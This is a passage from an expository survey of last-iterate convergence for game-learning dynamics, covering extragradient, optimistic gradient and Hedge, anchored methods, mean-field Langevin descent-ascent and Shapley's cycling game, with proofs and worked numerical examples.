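The players play w_t, and z_t is used only to compute the next move. Without constraints, the rule simplifies to w_{t+1} = w_t + 2ηF(w_t) − ηF(w_{t−1}), which applies the idea behind optimistic Hedge to gradients.

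With η = 0.5, gradient descent-ascent multiplies the squared distance by 1.25 in each step, and extragradient multiplies it by 0.8125. Optimistic gradient has no constant factor, but in the long run it roughly halves the squared distance per round. Starting from (0.4, 0), the gap |x| + |y| develops as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
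| Extragradient | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

### Why the gap alone rarely gives a proof

Under extragradient, the distance to the equilibrium falls by about 10% in every step of this example, but the gap rises in steps 1 and 4. As in continuous time, turning towards a diagonal raises the gap, and this increase can outweigh the decrease from moving inwards.

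Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, ran extragradient on a game in which each player chooses two numbers between 0 and 10. The gap fell from 0.605 to 0.585, then rose to 0.591. In similar games, the natural residual and the length of the steps also rose at times. So no one can prove that the gap falls at every step of extragradient.

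One option is to prove a weaker result, a bound on the smallest gap in any round so far. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes this best-iterate gap from the gap of the average strategies and the gap of the last iterate. The best-iterate gap is easier to bound because if the gaps over T rounds add up to at most C, the smallest is at most C/T.

Optimistic algorithms provide such a sum, the total squared movement of both players. In the regret bound for optimistic Hedge, this total has the coefficient η − 1/(4η), which is negative for η < 1/2. The two regrets in a zero-sum game cannot add up to less than zero, so the total stays bounded however many rounds are played. For rock-paper-scissors with η = 1/4, it is at most 12.4, so in 1,000 rounds at least one has a squared movement of at most 0.0124.

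For methods based on Euclidean distance, players who barely move must be close to equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues use this to show that at least one of the first O(1/ε²) rounds gives an ε-equilibrium. The result holds even if the players use different optimistic algorithms, and it covers every game in which the sum of the regrets cannot be negative. This is enough to compute an ε-equilibrium, since one can measure the gap in each round and keep the best profile, but it doesn't rule out that the players move away afterwards.

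### A quantity that never rises

If the best-iterate argument applies to a quantity that never rises, the last value is also the smallest, so the bound holds for the last iterate. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng found that the residual r(z) never rises under extragradient. The residual is the length of the gradient F(z) after removing the part that points out of the strategy set, and it satisfies V(z) ≤ D · r(z).

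The proof assumes that the game is monotone, meaning (F(z) − F(z')) · (z − z') ≤ 0 for all profiles z and z', as in every convex-concave game with differentiable payoffs. It also assumes that F is L-Lipschitz, meaning ‖F(z) − F(z')‖ ≤ L‖z − z'‖. The argument is short without constraints, where r(z) = ‖F(z)‖. Let z be the current profile, h = z + ηF(z) the trial point and z⁺ = z + ηF(h) the next profile, with η < 1/L.

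1. Apply monotonicity to z and z⁺. Since z⁺ − z = ηF(h), it gives F(h) · F(z⁺) ≤ F(h) · F(z).
2. Apply the Lipschitz condition to h and z⁺. Since z⁺ − h = η(F(h) − F(z)) and ηL < 1, it gives ‖F(h) − F(z⁺)‖ ≤ ‖F(h) − F(z)‖.
3. Square the second inequality and expand it. The terms ‖F(h)‖² cancel, and step 1 takes care of the products, which leaves ‖F(z⁺)‖ ≤ ‖F(z)‖.

The rate comes from the distance to an equilibrium z*, where F(z*) = 0:

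4. Expand ‖z⁺ − z*‖². Monotonicity gives F(h) · (h − z*) ≤ 0, so the squared distance falls by at least η²‖F(z)‖² − η²‖F(h) − F(z)‖².
5. By the Lipschitz condition, this is at least η²(1 − η²L²) · r(z)².
6. Add up T steps. The total decrease cannot exceed the initial squared distance, and each of the residuals is at least as large as the last one. Hence r(z_T) ≤ dist(z_0) / (η√(1 − η²L²) · √T).

For U(x, y) = xy, L = 1 and step 5 holds with equality, which gives the factor 1 − η² + η⁴ again.

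With constraints, each projection adds conditions, and the proof is much harder to find. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng searched for it by computer. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative, so the computer looked for a way to write the decrease of the squared residual as such a sum, plus terms whose sign the assumptions determine. Their original certificate was an identity of degree 8 in 27 variables, which they later replaced by a simpler one. The resulting bound has an extra factor of 3:

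V(z_T) ≤ D · r(z_T) ≤ 3D · dist(z_0) / (η√(1 − η²L²) · √T).

For optimistic gradient, they could not show that the residual itself never rises. Through the computer search they found a corrected quantity, r(z_t)² + ‖F(z_t) − F(w_t)‖², which never rises if η < 1/(2L) and again gives a rate of order 1/√T. In the example, it falls from 0.16 to 0.14, 0.12, 0.095 and 0.07 in the first rounds, even though η = 0.5 is just outside the range that the proof covers.

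### How fast the gap falls

*Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate in Smooth Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) had already proved the same rate for extragradient without constraints, under an additional smoothness condition. It also proved that no method in a broad class, which includes extragradient and optimistic gradient with fixed step sizes, can guarantee a last-iterate rate better than 1/√T. The averaged iterates of extragradient achieve 1/T.

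This lower bound is consistent with the example, where the distance shrinks by a constant factor per step, because the worst game depends on T. Suppose each player chooses two numbers in [−1, 1] and the payoff is U = x₁y₁ + 0.02x₂y₂. The first pair limits the step size to η < 1, and each step multiplies the second pair's squared distance from equilibrium by about 1 − 0.0004η², which is close to 1. With η = 0.5 and a start at x₂ = 1, y₂ = 0, the second pair's distance after 10,000 steps is still 61% of its initial value, and the gap is at least 0.012. In general, replacing 0.02 by 1/(η√T) gives a game whose gap after T steps is of order 1/√T. If the players continue in the same game for far longer than T steps, the gap shrinks geometrically toward zero.

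Accelerated methods guarantee a gap of order 1/T for the last iterate. In step t, they also pull the iterate back towards the starting point z_0, with a weight of about 1/t. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng credit Yoon and Ryu with proving in 2021 that the 1/T rate is the best possible for the residual. Acceleration improves the worst-case guarantee, but the pull can slow convergence in easy games. For U(x, y) = xy with η = 0.5, after 100 steps from (0.4, 0) the distance to equilibrium is about 0.008 with the pull and 0.00001 without it.

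In matrix games the rate is eventually geometric, because the residual is at least (c/D) · dist(z), where c > 0 depends on the game. With constraints, extragradient lowers the squared distance by at least (1 − η²L²)‖z_t − h_t‖² per step, and the residual after the step is at most (1 + ηL + η²L²)‖z_t − h_t‖/η. Combining the three inequalities gives

(1 + ρ) · dist(z_{t+1})² ≤ dist(z_t)², where ρ = (1 − η²L²) · (ηc / (D(1 + ηL + η²L²)))².

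Wei and colleagues had already proved a geometric rate for optimistic gradient in such games, but the constant c may be exponentially small in the number of strategies.

In rock-paper-scissors, L = √3, D = 2 and c = 1/√2. If both players start with rock and use η = 1/(2L), extragradient brings the gap to at most 0.01 in about 50 steps. The general bound guarantees this only after 7.7 million steps, and the geometric bound after 4,300.

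### Optimistic multiplicative weights

In matrix games with a unique equilibrium, the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights (also called optimistic Hedge) also converges, and Wei and colleagues proved a geometric rate with a constant that depends on the game. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that a better analysis cannot remove this dependence, although for several years it had seemed likely that one would.

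In their game, the row player pays the column player the amount shown, where δ is small:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), and the column player chooses column 1 slightly less than half the time. If both players start with an even mix, play goes through three stages:

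1. Column 2 pays better at first, so the column player moves towards it. Row 2 then becomes expensive, and the row player moves towards row 1.
2. Once the row player almost always chooses row 1, column 1 pays better, but by at most δ per round. The column player therefore needs about 1/δ rounds to return to an even mix. All this time row 1 is cheaper than row 2, and its lead in the totals grows to the order of 1/δ.
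3. When column 1 becomes more likely than column 2, row 2 is the cheaper row. But the algorithm weighs the rows by their totals, and row 2 needs another 1/δ rounds or so to catch up. Meanwhile, the column player keeps moving towards column 1.

At the end of the third stage, the gap is above a constant that does not depend on δ. The players' strategies then go round again in smaller and smaller loops. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of row 2 sometimes fell below e⁻⁵⁰, so the calculation needed 1,000 digits of precision.

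For any number of rounds, the gap is still large if δ is small enough. So with a fixed step size, this algorithm's last iterate has no bound that tends to zero and depends only on the numbers of actions and rounds. Optimistic gradient has such a bound, of order 1/√T times a polynomial in the numbers of actions. The argument from small movements fails here too, because in the third stage both players barely move although the row player could gain a lot by switching.

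The difference comes from how the algorithms use past gradients. Under optimistic gradient, once the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1, further rounds that favour row 1 change nothing, because the projection cuts off the excess. As soon as row 2 has the lower loss, the player starts shifting probability to it. Cai, Kroer and colleagues call this forgetting. The shape of the penalty matters less, since they show that a version of optimistic gradient that adds up all past gradients before projecting is just as slow in this game. They conjecture that shrinking step sizes would not help either, and in their experiment such steps made the loops smaller but longer.

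### Pulling players towards an anchor

Gradient descent-ascent fails on U(x, y) = xy because the payoffs have no curvature to pull the players towards the equilibrium. Subtracting (μ/2)‖z_i − σ_i‖² from each player's payoff, where σ is a chosen anchor profile, adds curvature. The new game is strongly monotone, so gradient steps with a small enough step size η converge to its equilibrium at a geometric rate.

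This equilibrium is slightly wrong for the original game. If the anchor is (0.4, 0) and μ = 0.5, the perturbed equilibrium of U(x, y) = xy is (0.08, −0.16), where the original gap is 0.24. In general, let z be the perturbed equilibrium. The perturbed gradient F(z) − μ(z − σ) must point out of the strategy set or be zero, so the residual of the original game is at most μ‖z − σ‖, and

V(z) ≤ μD · ‖z − σ‖.

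A small μ makes the error small but slows convergence. Alternatively, the players can keep μ fixed and take their current strategies as the new anchor each time they come close to the perturbed equilibrium. In the example, each update of the anchor multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.45, so the distance falls from 0.4 to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04. Once the anchor hardly moves from one update to the next, the gap is small by the inequality above.

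*Slingshot Perturbation to Learning in Monotone Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) analyses both versions for monotone games with any number of players. The strategies converge to an approximate equilibrium if the anchor is fixed, as in magnetic mirror descent, and to an exact one if it is updated periodically, as in regularised Nash dynamics. With exact gradients, the gap of the last iterate after T rounds is at most of order (ln T)/√T.

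A later method by Abe and colleagues pulls the players towards a weighted average of the current anchor σ_k and the first anchor σ_1, (kσ_k + σ_1)/(k + 1). This resembles the pull towards the starting point in accelerated methods, and it improves the rate to (ln T)/T. They bound the gradient version of the gap, so the bound also holds for V.

Perturbed payoffs are attractive mainly because they tolerate noisy gradients. The proofs for optimistic methods mostly require exact gradients, and Abe, Ariu and colleagues report that optimistic multiplicative weights with noisy gradients kept orbiting the equilibrium in earlier experiments. With an anchor, the players can average out the noise before each anchor update by lowering their step size, but this takes many rounds. In the improved method, each anchor stays in place for about T^(6/7) rounds, which leaves only about T^(1/7) updates, and the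 expected gap is of order (ln T)/T^(1/7). Ignoring the logarithm, a bound 10 times smaller requires 10 million times as many rounds, compared with 10 billion times as many at the original version's rate of T^(−1/10).

### Multiplicative weights with a long trial step

The dynamics that Fasoulakis and colleagues study, called FLBR-MWU for "forward looking best-response multiplicative weights update", take a trial step and a real step like extragradient, but with very different sizes. With payoffs R between 0 and 1, the row player computes

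trial step: x̂_i proportional to x_i · exp(ξ(Ry)_i),
real step: new x_i proportional to x_i · exp(η(Rŷ)_i),

and the column player does the same with the signs reversed. The rate η is small and ξ is large. As ξ grows, the trial strategy approaches a best response to the opponent's current strategy.

The gap enters the proof through the trial step. Let K_t be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an equilibrium and the strategies after step t. Each real step lowers K_t by at least η · (x̂ᵀRy − xᵀRŷ) − 4η². If x̂ and ŷ are nearly best responses, the bracket is nearly the gap. For games with n actions per player, an even mix at the start and a large enough ξ, this gives

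V(x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}) ≤ (K_{t−1} − K_t)/η + 4(ln n + 1)η.

As long as the gap is above (4 ln n + 6)η, the divergence therefore falls by at least 2η² per step. It starts at no more than 2 ln n and cannot become negative, so the gap must drop to that level within (ln n)/η² steps. For n = 3 and η = 0.01, the players reach a gap of 0.104 within 11,000 steps. Fasoulakis and colleagues describe this phase as geometric, but their geometric bound on the gap is less informative than this step count. It is still above 400 after 11,000 steps, although the gap can never exceed 1.

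To get from there to the exact equilibrium, they assume that it is unique and that η is small enough. Near the equilibrium, one step of the dynamics is approximately linear, and if ηξ < 1, it shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor in a suitable norm. The gap therefore also falls geometrically. As with optimistic multiplicative weights, the factor depends on the game. The first phase, however, needs ηξ > 1, so the proof covers both phases only if the players reduce ξ in between.

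The experiments show the same problem. In rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1 and exact best responses as trial steps, the method stalled at a gap of about 0.01. Fasoulakis and colleagues then switched to ξ = 100 whenever the gap had not fallen for 200 steps, a rule the players can apply without knowing the equilibrium. After the switch, the method overtook optimistic gradient. It also outperformed optimistic gradient in larger versions of rock-paper-scissors and performed about the same in random games with 101 actions per player, where the switch never occurred. In the two-row game with small δ, it was also faster than optimistic gradient, which suggests that the long trial step helps it forget past play.

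This method can have large regret. In matching pennies, if both trial and real steps count as rounds, then for any number of rounds there is a starting point from which the row player earns at least 0.43 less per round than the best fixed strategy would have. The bound on the gap of average strategies therefore gives no guarantee for it.

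## Continuous games played with probability distributions

The convergence proofs for gradient methods assume a convex-concave payoff. Many games with continuous strategies don't have one, and they may have no pure-strategy equilibrium, as in the earlier game U(x, y) = (x − y)² on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

This game does have an equilibrium if the players may randomise. The maximiser chooses 1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, and the minimiser always chooses 0. The payoff is then 1, and the maximiser cannot raise it because x² ≤ 1. If the minimiser switched to y, the expected payoff would be ((1 − y)² + (1 + y)²)/2 = 1 + y², which is at least 1.

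Glicksberg proved in 1952 that such a mixed equilibrium exists whenever the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. Let U(p, q) be the average of U(x, y) when the maximiser draws x from the probability distribution p and the minimiser draws y from q. This average is linear in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p, even when U(x, y) is nonlinear in x and y, so the players are in effect playing a matrix game with infinitely many rows and columns.

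### The gap on distributions

As in a matrix game, some single strategy is always a best response, so the gap is

V(p, q) = max over x' of U(x', q) − min over y' of U(p, y').

Papers on these games usually call it the Nikaido-Isoda error. For U(x, y) = (x − y)² it depends only on means and variances. If q has mean m and variance v_q, and p has variance v_p, then

V(p, q) = (1 + |m|)² + v_q − v_p.

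When both players choose single numbers, the variances are zero, which gives the earlier result (1 + |y|)². The maximiser can reduce the gap only by spreading out its distribution, whose variance v_p is at most 1. The even mix of −1 and 1 has variance 1.

Computing V requires maximizing x' ↦ U(x', q), which may have many local maxima. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues run gradient ascent from 2,000 random starting points and keep the best result, so their figures are lower bounds.

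### Adding entropy

Most of the convergence results concern a modified game that rewards players for spreading out. The entropy S(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx is large for spread-out densities and −∞ for a distribution on finitely many points. With a strength τ > 0, the regularised payoff is

U_τ(p, q) = U(p, q) + τS(p) − τS(q).

The maximiser's best response to q now has a formula, p̂(x) = exp(U(x, q)/τ)/Z, where Z makes the density integrate to 1. To check this, insert p̂ into the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p | p̂) = ∫ p log(p/p̂). For every p,

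U(p, q) + τS(p) = τ log Z − τ KL(p | p̂).

The right side is largest at p = p̂, and a player who uses p instead forgoes τ KL(p | p̂). The minimiser's best response is q̂(y), proportional to exp(−U(p, y)/τ). Adding the two players' possible gains gives the regularised gap

V_τ(p, q) = τ KL(p | p̂) + τ KL(q | q̂).

The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium (p*, q*). With p* and q* as the deviations, the argument used earlier for strongly curved payoffs gives

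V_τ(p, q) ≥ τ KL(p | p*) + τ KL(q | q*).

A small regularised gap therefore guarantees that the players are near the regularised equilibrium, although the guarantee weakens as τ shrinks.

The regularised equilibrium is not quite an equilibrium of the original game. For U(x, y) = (x − y)², the regularised equilibrium densities are proportional to exp(x²/τ) and exp(−y²/τ). Their ordinary gap V is about 1.5τ for small τ, or 0.16 at τ = 0.1 and 0.015 at τ = 0.01. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove a general bound on the gap that is proportional to τ up to a logarithmic factor. The bound grows with the dimension of the strategy sets, because in high dimensions the nearly best strategies take up a tiny share of the space. The regularised equilibrium also gives every number a positive density, whereas the exact equilibrium uses only three numbers.

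A small τ slows convergence. If a player's payoff has several peaks, random noise has to move strategies across the valleys between them, and the time this takes grows exponentially with 1/τ.

### Particles and their mean-field limit

A computer can represent each distribution by N strategies, called particles. In Langevin descent-ascent, every particle follows the slope of its average payoff against the opponent's particles and receives independent random kicks:

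dX_i = (1/N) Σ_j ∇ₓU(X_i, Y_j) dt + √(2τ) dB_i,

dY_j = −(1/N) Σ_i ∇ᵧU(X_i, Y_j) dt + √(2τ) dB'_j,

where B_i and B'_j are independent Brownian motions. Without the noise, particles can get stuck. This happens in the game U(x, y) = (x − y)² if all of them start at 0.

As N grows, the random motion of the particles averages out and the two distributions follow a deterministic equation, the mean-field limit. In one dimension it reads

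∂p/∂t = τ ∂²p/∂x² − ∂/∂x (p · ∂U(x, q)/∂x),

with the sign of the last term reversed for q. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that over any fixed period the gap of the particles approaches the gap of the limit. They also prove that if the limit equation settles down, it does so at the regularised equilibrium. Whether it settles down was left open.

A stronger result holds for a second method, which needs no entropy. Each particle also carries a weight, which grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the player's average, as in multiplicative weights. The proof treats the movement of the positions as a disturbance of the regret bound for the weights. If the weights change at speed a and the positions at speed b, then after time t regret contributes roughly 1/(at) to the gap of the time averages, and the movement contributes roughly bt. These are equal at t = 1/√(ab), where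 the gap is of order √(b/a), apart from a slightly worse exponent. To reach a gap of order ε, the positions must therefore move about 1/ε² times more slowly than the weights.

In the experiments, faster movement worked better than this analysis suggests, and the theory does not explain why. The test games had polynomial payoffs on spheres. After 30,000 steps in low dimensions, a method that changed only the weights did about as well as one that also moved the strategies. In high dimensions its gaps were much larger, because a fixed set of strategies cannot cover the space.

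The same method can train a mixture of GANs. On a standard set of small photographs, a mixture of more than five generators and more than two discriminators trained as fast as an ordinary GAN. The generators tended to specialise in different types of image.

### Best response flow

Lascu, Majka and Szpruch (2023), in *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow*, let each distribution move towards its regularised best response:

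dp/dt = p̂ − p, dq/dt = q̂ − q.

The regularised gap then falls at least as fast as e^(−t). The proof resembles the one for the best response dynamics of matrix games, where dV/dt ≤ −V, but it has to account for the entropy terms:

1. Write the best-response values as A(q) = U(p̂, q) + τS(p̂) and B(p) = U(p, q̂) − τS(q̂). Then V_τ = A(q) − B(p) − τS(p) − τS(q).
2. Differentiate A and B with p̂ and q̂ held fixed, as the envelope theorem allows. Since U is linear in each distribution, dA/dt = U(p̂, q̂) − U(p̂, q) and dB/dt = U(p̂, q̂) − U(p, q̂).
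3. Subtract. The term U(p̂, q̂) cancels, and d(A − B)/dt = −(A − B) + τS(p̂) + τS(q̂).
4. Entropy is concave, so moving p towards p̂ raises S(p) at a rate of at least S(p̂) − S(p). The same holds for q.
5. Combine steps 3 and 4. The entropies of p̂ and q̂ cancel, which leaves dV_τ/dt ≤ −V_τ.

The rate does not depend on τ or the size of the payoffs. The lower bound on V_τ implies that the divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most e^(−t) · V_τ(0)/τ. Lascu and colleagues also treat payoffs that are convex-concave but not linear in the distributions. For these payoffs, they differentiate the sum of the two divergences KL(p | p̂) + KL(q | q̂), which still decays like e^(−t). The regularised gap is at most τ times this sum.

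The fast rate does not include the computation needed to find p̂ and q̂. Their formulas are explicit, but drawing samples from exp(U(x, q)/τ) is slow when U(x, q) has several peaks and τ is small. A later algorithm by Kim and others samples the best responses with an inner loop of noisy gradient steps and updates the distributions in an outer loop. The outer loop needs on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) steps to reach a gap of ε, and each step requires a complete run of the inner loop.

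The payoff may not be convex-concave even in the distributions, for example when each distribution describes the parameters of a neural network that chooses the player's actions. For this case, Lascu and Majka (2025), in *Non-convex entropic mean-field optimization via Best Response flow*, prove exponential convergence only if the regularisation is strong enough for the map from (p, q) to (p̂, q̂) to bring any two profiles closer together. The strength required depends on the payoff, so one cannot make the bias arbitrarily small.

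### Mirror descent-ascent

Mirror descent-ascent works in rounds and applies directly to the original game. With entropy as its measure of distance, it is the multiplicative weights update for densities, in which the maximiser multiplies p(x) by exp(ηU(x, q)) and rescales. Lascu and colleagues compare two versions. In the simultaneous version, each player responds to the opponent's previous distribution, while in the sequential version the second player responds to the distribution the first has just chosen.

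Both proofs add up, over the rounds, the change in the divergence between a fixed deviation and the current distribution. For the simultaneous version, this bounds the gap of the average distributions after T rounds by

C₁η + C₂/(Tη),

and η of order 1/√T gives a gap of order T^(−1/2). In the sequential version, the errors of first order in η cancel. What remains is the difference between the divergence from the old distribution to the new one and the divergence in the opposite direction. For small steps the two directions almost agree, and their difference is of order η³ per round. After division by η, the first term of the bound becomes C₁η², so a step of order T^(−1/3) gives a gap of order T^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 simultaneous rounds or 1,000 sequential ones.

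The constant C₂ includes the largest divergence from any allowed deviation to the starting distribution. With entropy, this divergence is infinite if a deviation may put all its probability on one point, so the theorem covers only a restricted class of distributions, for example densities that are at most a fixed multiple of the starting density. The gap in the theorem is then computed only over deviations within that class.

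### Exact equilibria with few strategies

If a player stores N moving particles and averages over T rounds, the average contains up to NT different strategies, which is too many when each one is a neural network. Wang and Chizat (2023), in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, therefore prove that the current particles converge, without entropy regularization.

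Each particle has a weight and a position. In each step, the players move to the equilibrium of a local game that penalizes changes in weight (by a Kullback-Leibler divergence) and in position (by a squared distance). As in extragradient, the players respond to where the opponent is going. A version that needs less computation replaces the exact solution with two gradient steps, and it converged in the same way in experiments.

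If the method starts close enough to the equilibrium, both the gap and the distance to the equilibrium shrink exponentially. The theorem requires that

- the strategies are points on a torus, meaning that each coordinate is an angle and the set has no edges;
- the equilibrium is unique, and each player uses only finitely many strategies in it;
- all other strategies do strictly worse against the opponent's equilibrium distribution, and the payoff curves away from each equilibrium strategy.

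Usually one can check the last two conditions only after finding the equilibrium. The players can get a good enough start by taking many particles, keeping them in place, running multiplicative weights and averaging the result. In high dimensions this warm-up may need a huge number of particles, so the exponential rate does not describe the total computation. The simplest version of the method, with ordinary gradient steps for weights and positions, failed to converge in some of the experiments.

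### The open problem of Langevin descent-ascent

Langevin descent-ascent is easier to run than any of these methods because it needs only gradients and noise, but for years nobody knew whether its mean-field limit converges. In 2024 Wang and Chizat posed this as an open problem, asking whether the distributions always converge to the regularised equilibrium, whether they at least do so when they start near it, and how fast.

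There were reasons to expect Langevin descent-ascent to converge. Noise blurs cycles like those of gradient descent-ascent in the game U(x, y) = xy. If the opponent's distribution stays fixed, the noise alone brings a player's distribution to the best response at an exponential rate. Cai and colleagues had also proved convergence when U is strongly concave in x and strongly convex in y. But both best responses move while the players approach them. The resulting terms cancel under best response flow but need not cancel under Langevin descent-ascent.

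One way around this is to let one player move much faster than the other. The fast player is then always close to a best response, and the slow player in effect solves a single-player problem. Lu and Monmarché (2025), in *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, instead keep all players at the same speed, but let each respond to a discounted average of the opponents' past distributions. If q̄ is the average of q, then

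dq̄/dt = λ(q̄-target − q̄), with the current q as the target.

When λ is small, p settles near the best response to q̄, and q near the best response to p̄, before the averages change much. The averages then approximately follow the best response flow, slowed by the factor λ. For fixed τ and small enough λ, the distributions converge exponentially to the regularised equilibrium. The proof tracks the entropy of each player's distribution relative to its best response, and the zero-sum property again cancels the harmful terms. The proof also covers more than two players if the game consists of separate zero-sum games between pairs of players.

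To remove the bias, Lu and Monmarché lower τ logarithmically over time, while λ decreases like a power of t. The ordinary gap V then tends to zero. The noise has to decrease this slowly because the time needed to cross between peaks grows exponentially with 1/τ.

Two groups independently answered the local question for the unmodified dynamics in early 2026. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the players start close enough to the regularised equilibrium, their Wasserstein distance from it shrinks exponentially. This is the root mean square distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

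The proof uses the shape of the regularised payoff at the equilibrium. Each player's distribution is a best response there, and entropy makes it a strict one, so a small shift in probability lowers the player's regularised payoff by an amount proportional to the squared displacement. A similar inequality holds at nearby distributions, so the game behaves locally like a strongly convex-concave one, in which the distance to equilibrium contracts.

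Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, prove a similar result with a more explicit starting region. They measure closeness by a divergence that is infinite for any finite set of particles. Seo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is finite for such sets, so they can also treat N particles directly. The particles approach the equilibrium at a rate independent of N, up to an error that shrinks like an inverse power of N, and the guarantee lasts for a time that grows exponentially with N. Earlier comparisons with the mean-field limit were informative only up to times of order log N.

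### A payoff that keeps the players cycling

Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, showed that convergence can fail from other starting points. With the roles arranged so that x maximises, their payoff is

U(x, y) = kxy + x²/2 − x⁴/12 − y²/2 + y⁴/12,

where both players may choose any real number and k is at least 1. Apart from the coupling kxy, each player does best at √3 or −√3 and has a valley at 0.

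Consider first two players who each use a single strategy and follow their own slopes, without noise:

dx/dt = ky + x − x³/3, dy/dt = −kx + y − y³/3.

1. Let r² = x² + y². The coupling cancels, as it does for U = xy, and d(r²)/dt = 2r² − (2/3)(x⁴ + y⁴).
2. Since x⁴ + y⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, r² rises whenever it is below 3 and falls whenever it is above 6. Every path that doesn't start at (0, 0) therefore ends up in the ring 3 ≤ r² ≤ 6.
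3. Inside the ring, the pair (x, y) turns around the origin with an angular speed between k − 1/2 and k + 1/2, so it never stops. Exactly one closed path lies in the ring, and all paths except the one resting at (0, 0) approach it.

For large k, this limit cycle is nearly a circle of radius 2, because x⁴ + y⁴ averages 3r⁴/4 over one turn and the two terms in step 1 then balance at r² = 4. The gap stays large along the cycle. For example, it is about 7.5 at (2, 0) when k = 1.5.

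Now add noise, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the maximiser's distribution. The coupling pushes all of a player's particles equally, since it depends only on the opponent's mean, so it moves the cloud without spreading it. While the cloud is tight, its variance follows approximately

dv/dt = 2(1 − m²)v + 2τ.

When the cloud crosses the valley near 0, m² is below 1 and the cloud spreads. Further out, the curvature of the payoff squeezes it together. Over a full turn m² averages about 2, so the net effect is contraction and the variance stays near τ. If k is large, each turn is also too short for the cloud to spread much. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove that for large enough k and small enough τ, clouds that start on the cycle stay close to it forever.

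This is compatible with the local results, because the equilibrium looks very different from a tight cloud. By symmetry, both regularised equilibrium densities are proportional to exp((x²/2 − x⁴/12)/τ), with half of the probability around √3 and half around −√3. If a symmetric distribution with variance v shifts as a whole to mean m, the player's own terms push the mean at the rate

(1 − v)m − m³/3.

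For a tight cloud, v is close to 0 and the push near m = 0 is outward, which keeps the cycle going. At the equilibrium, v is close to 3 and the push is inward. For small τ, the game therefore has both a stable equilibrium and a stable cycle, and where the players start determines which one they reach.

In simulations with k = 1.5 and 500 particles per player, the particles cycled at τ = 0.25, but at τ = 0.5 each player's particles settled into a two-peaked distribution. More noise can therefore end the cycling, but it also increases the bias.

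The strategies in this example are unbounded, but Seo and colleagues explain that a periodic version of the payoff gives the same behaviour on a torus. The answer to the first question of 2024 is therefore no in general. With a finite number of particles, random kicks eventually carry the particles away from both the equilibrium and the cycle, but nobody knows whether they spend a negligible share of the time near the cycle in the long run.

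## Games with many players, general-sum games and stochastic games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the current payoffs cancel when we add up the players' gains. The proof that the gap falls like e^(−t) under the best response dynamics relies on this. In other games a correction term remains, and it can keep the gap away from zero forever.

### The correction term

Let A and B be the payoff matrices of the row and column players, and let S = A + B. As before, the players move towards their best responses α and β, so dx/dt = α − x and dy/dt = β − y. The gap is V = αᵀAy + xᵀBβ − xᵀSy.

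1. With α and β held fixed, as the envelope theorem allows, the two best-response payoffs change at the rates αᵀA(β − y) and (α − x)ᵀBβ.
2. The total current payoff xᵀSy changes at the rate (α − x)ᵀSy + xᵀS(β − y).
3. Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives

dV/dt = −V + (α − x)ᵀS(β − y).

The last term is zero in a zero-sum game, where S = 0, and can have either sign in other games. It is positive when the players' simultaneous movements raise their total payoff by more than the sum of what each movement would add alone.

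The café game with a third person who pays the winnings showed that the problem can remain with three or more players even when payoffs add up to zero. The calculation also works for zero-sum polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. In these games the best-response payoffs add up to V, which changes at the rate −V.

### Shapley's game

Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1963) gave the standard example of a gap that does not go to zero. In his game, with the numbers 2 and 3 swapped for both players, each player chooses a number from 1 to 3. The row player earns 1 if the numbers are equal. The column player earns 1 if their number is one ahead of the row player's, where 1 counts as one ahead of 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3, and each earns 1/3 on average.

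Suppose both players start with 1 and use fictitious play. The column player soon switches to 2, the row player follows, the column player moves on to 3, and so on. They cycle through six pairs: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1).

Each run on one pair is at least as long as the run before it. During r rounds of (1, 1), row 1 gains a lead of at least r over row 2. The row player leaves row 1 only when row 2 has caught up, and row 2 gains one point per round of (1, 2), so the run on (1, 2) lasts at least r rounds. The same argument applies to every later switch. Shapley calculated more precisely that each run is eventually 1.466 times as long as the one before, where 1.466 is the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1. A full cycle therefore takes about 9.9 times as many rounds as the previous cycle, and the averages never converge.

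The averages approach a six-sided cycle instead. At one corner, the row player's average is (0.594, 0.129, 0.277), the column player's is (0.406, 0.406, 0.189), and the gap is 0.277. Between corners the gap rises to 0.287 and falls back, so it never gets close to zero.

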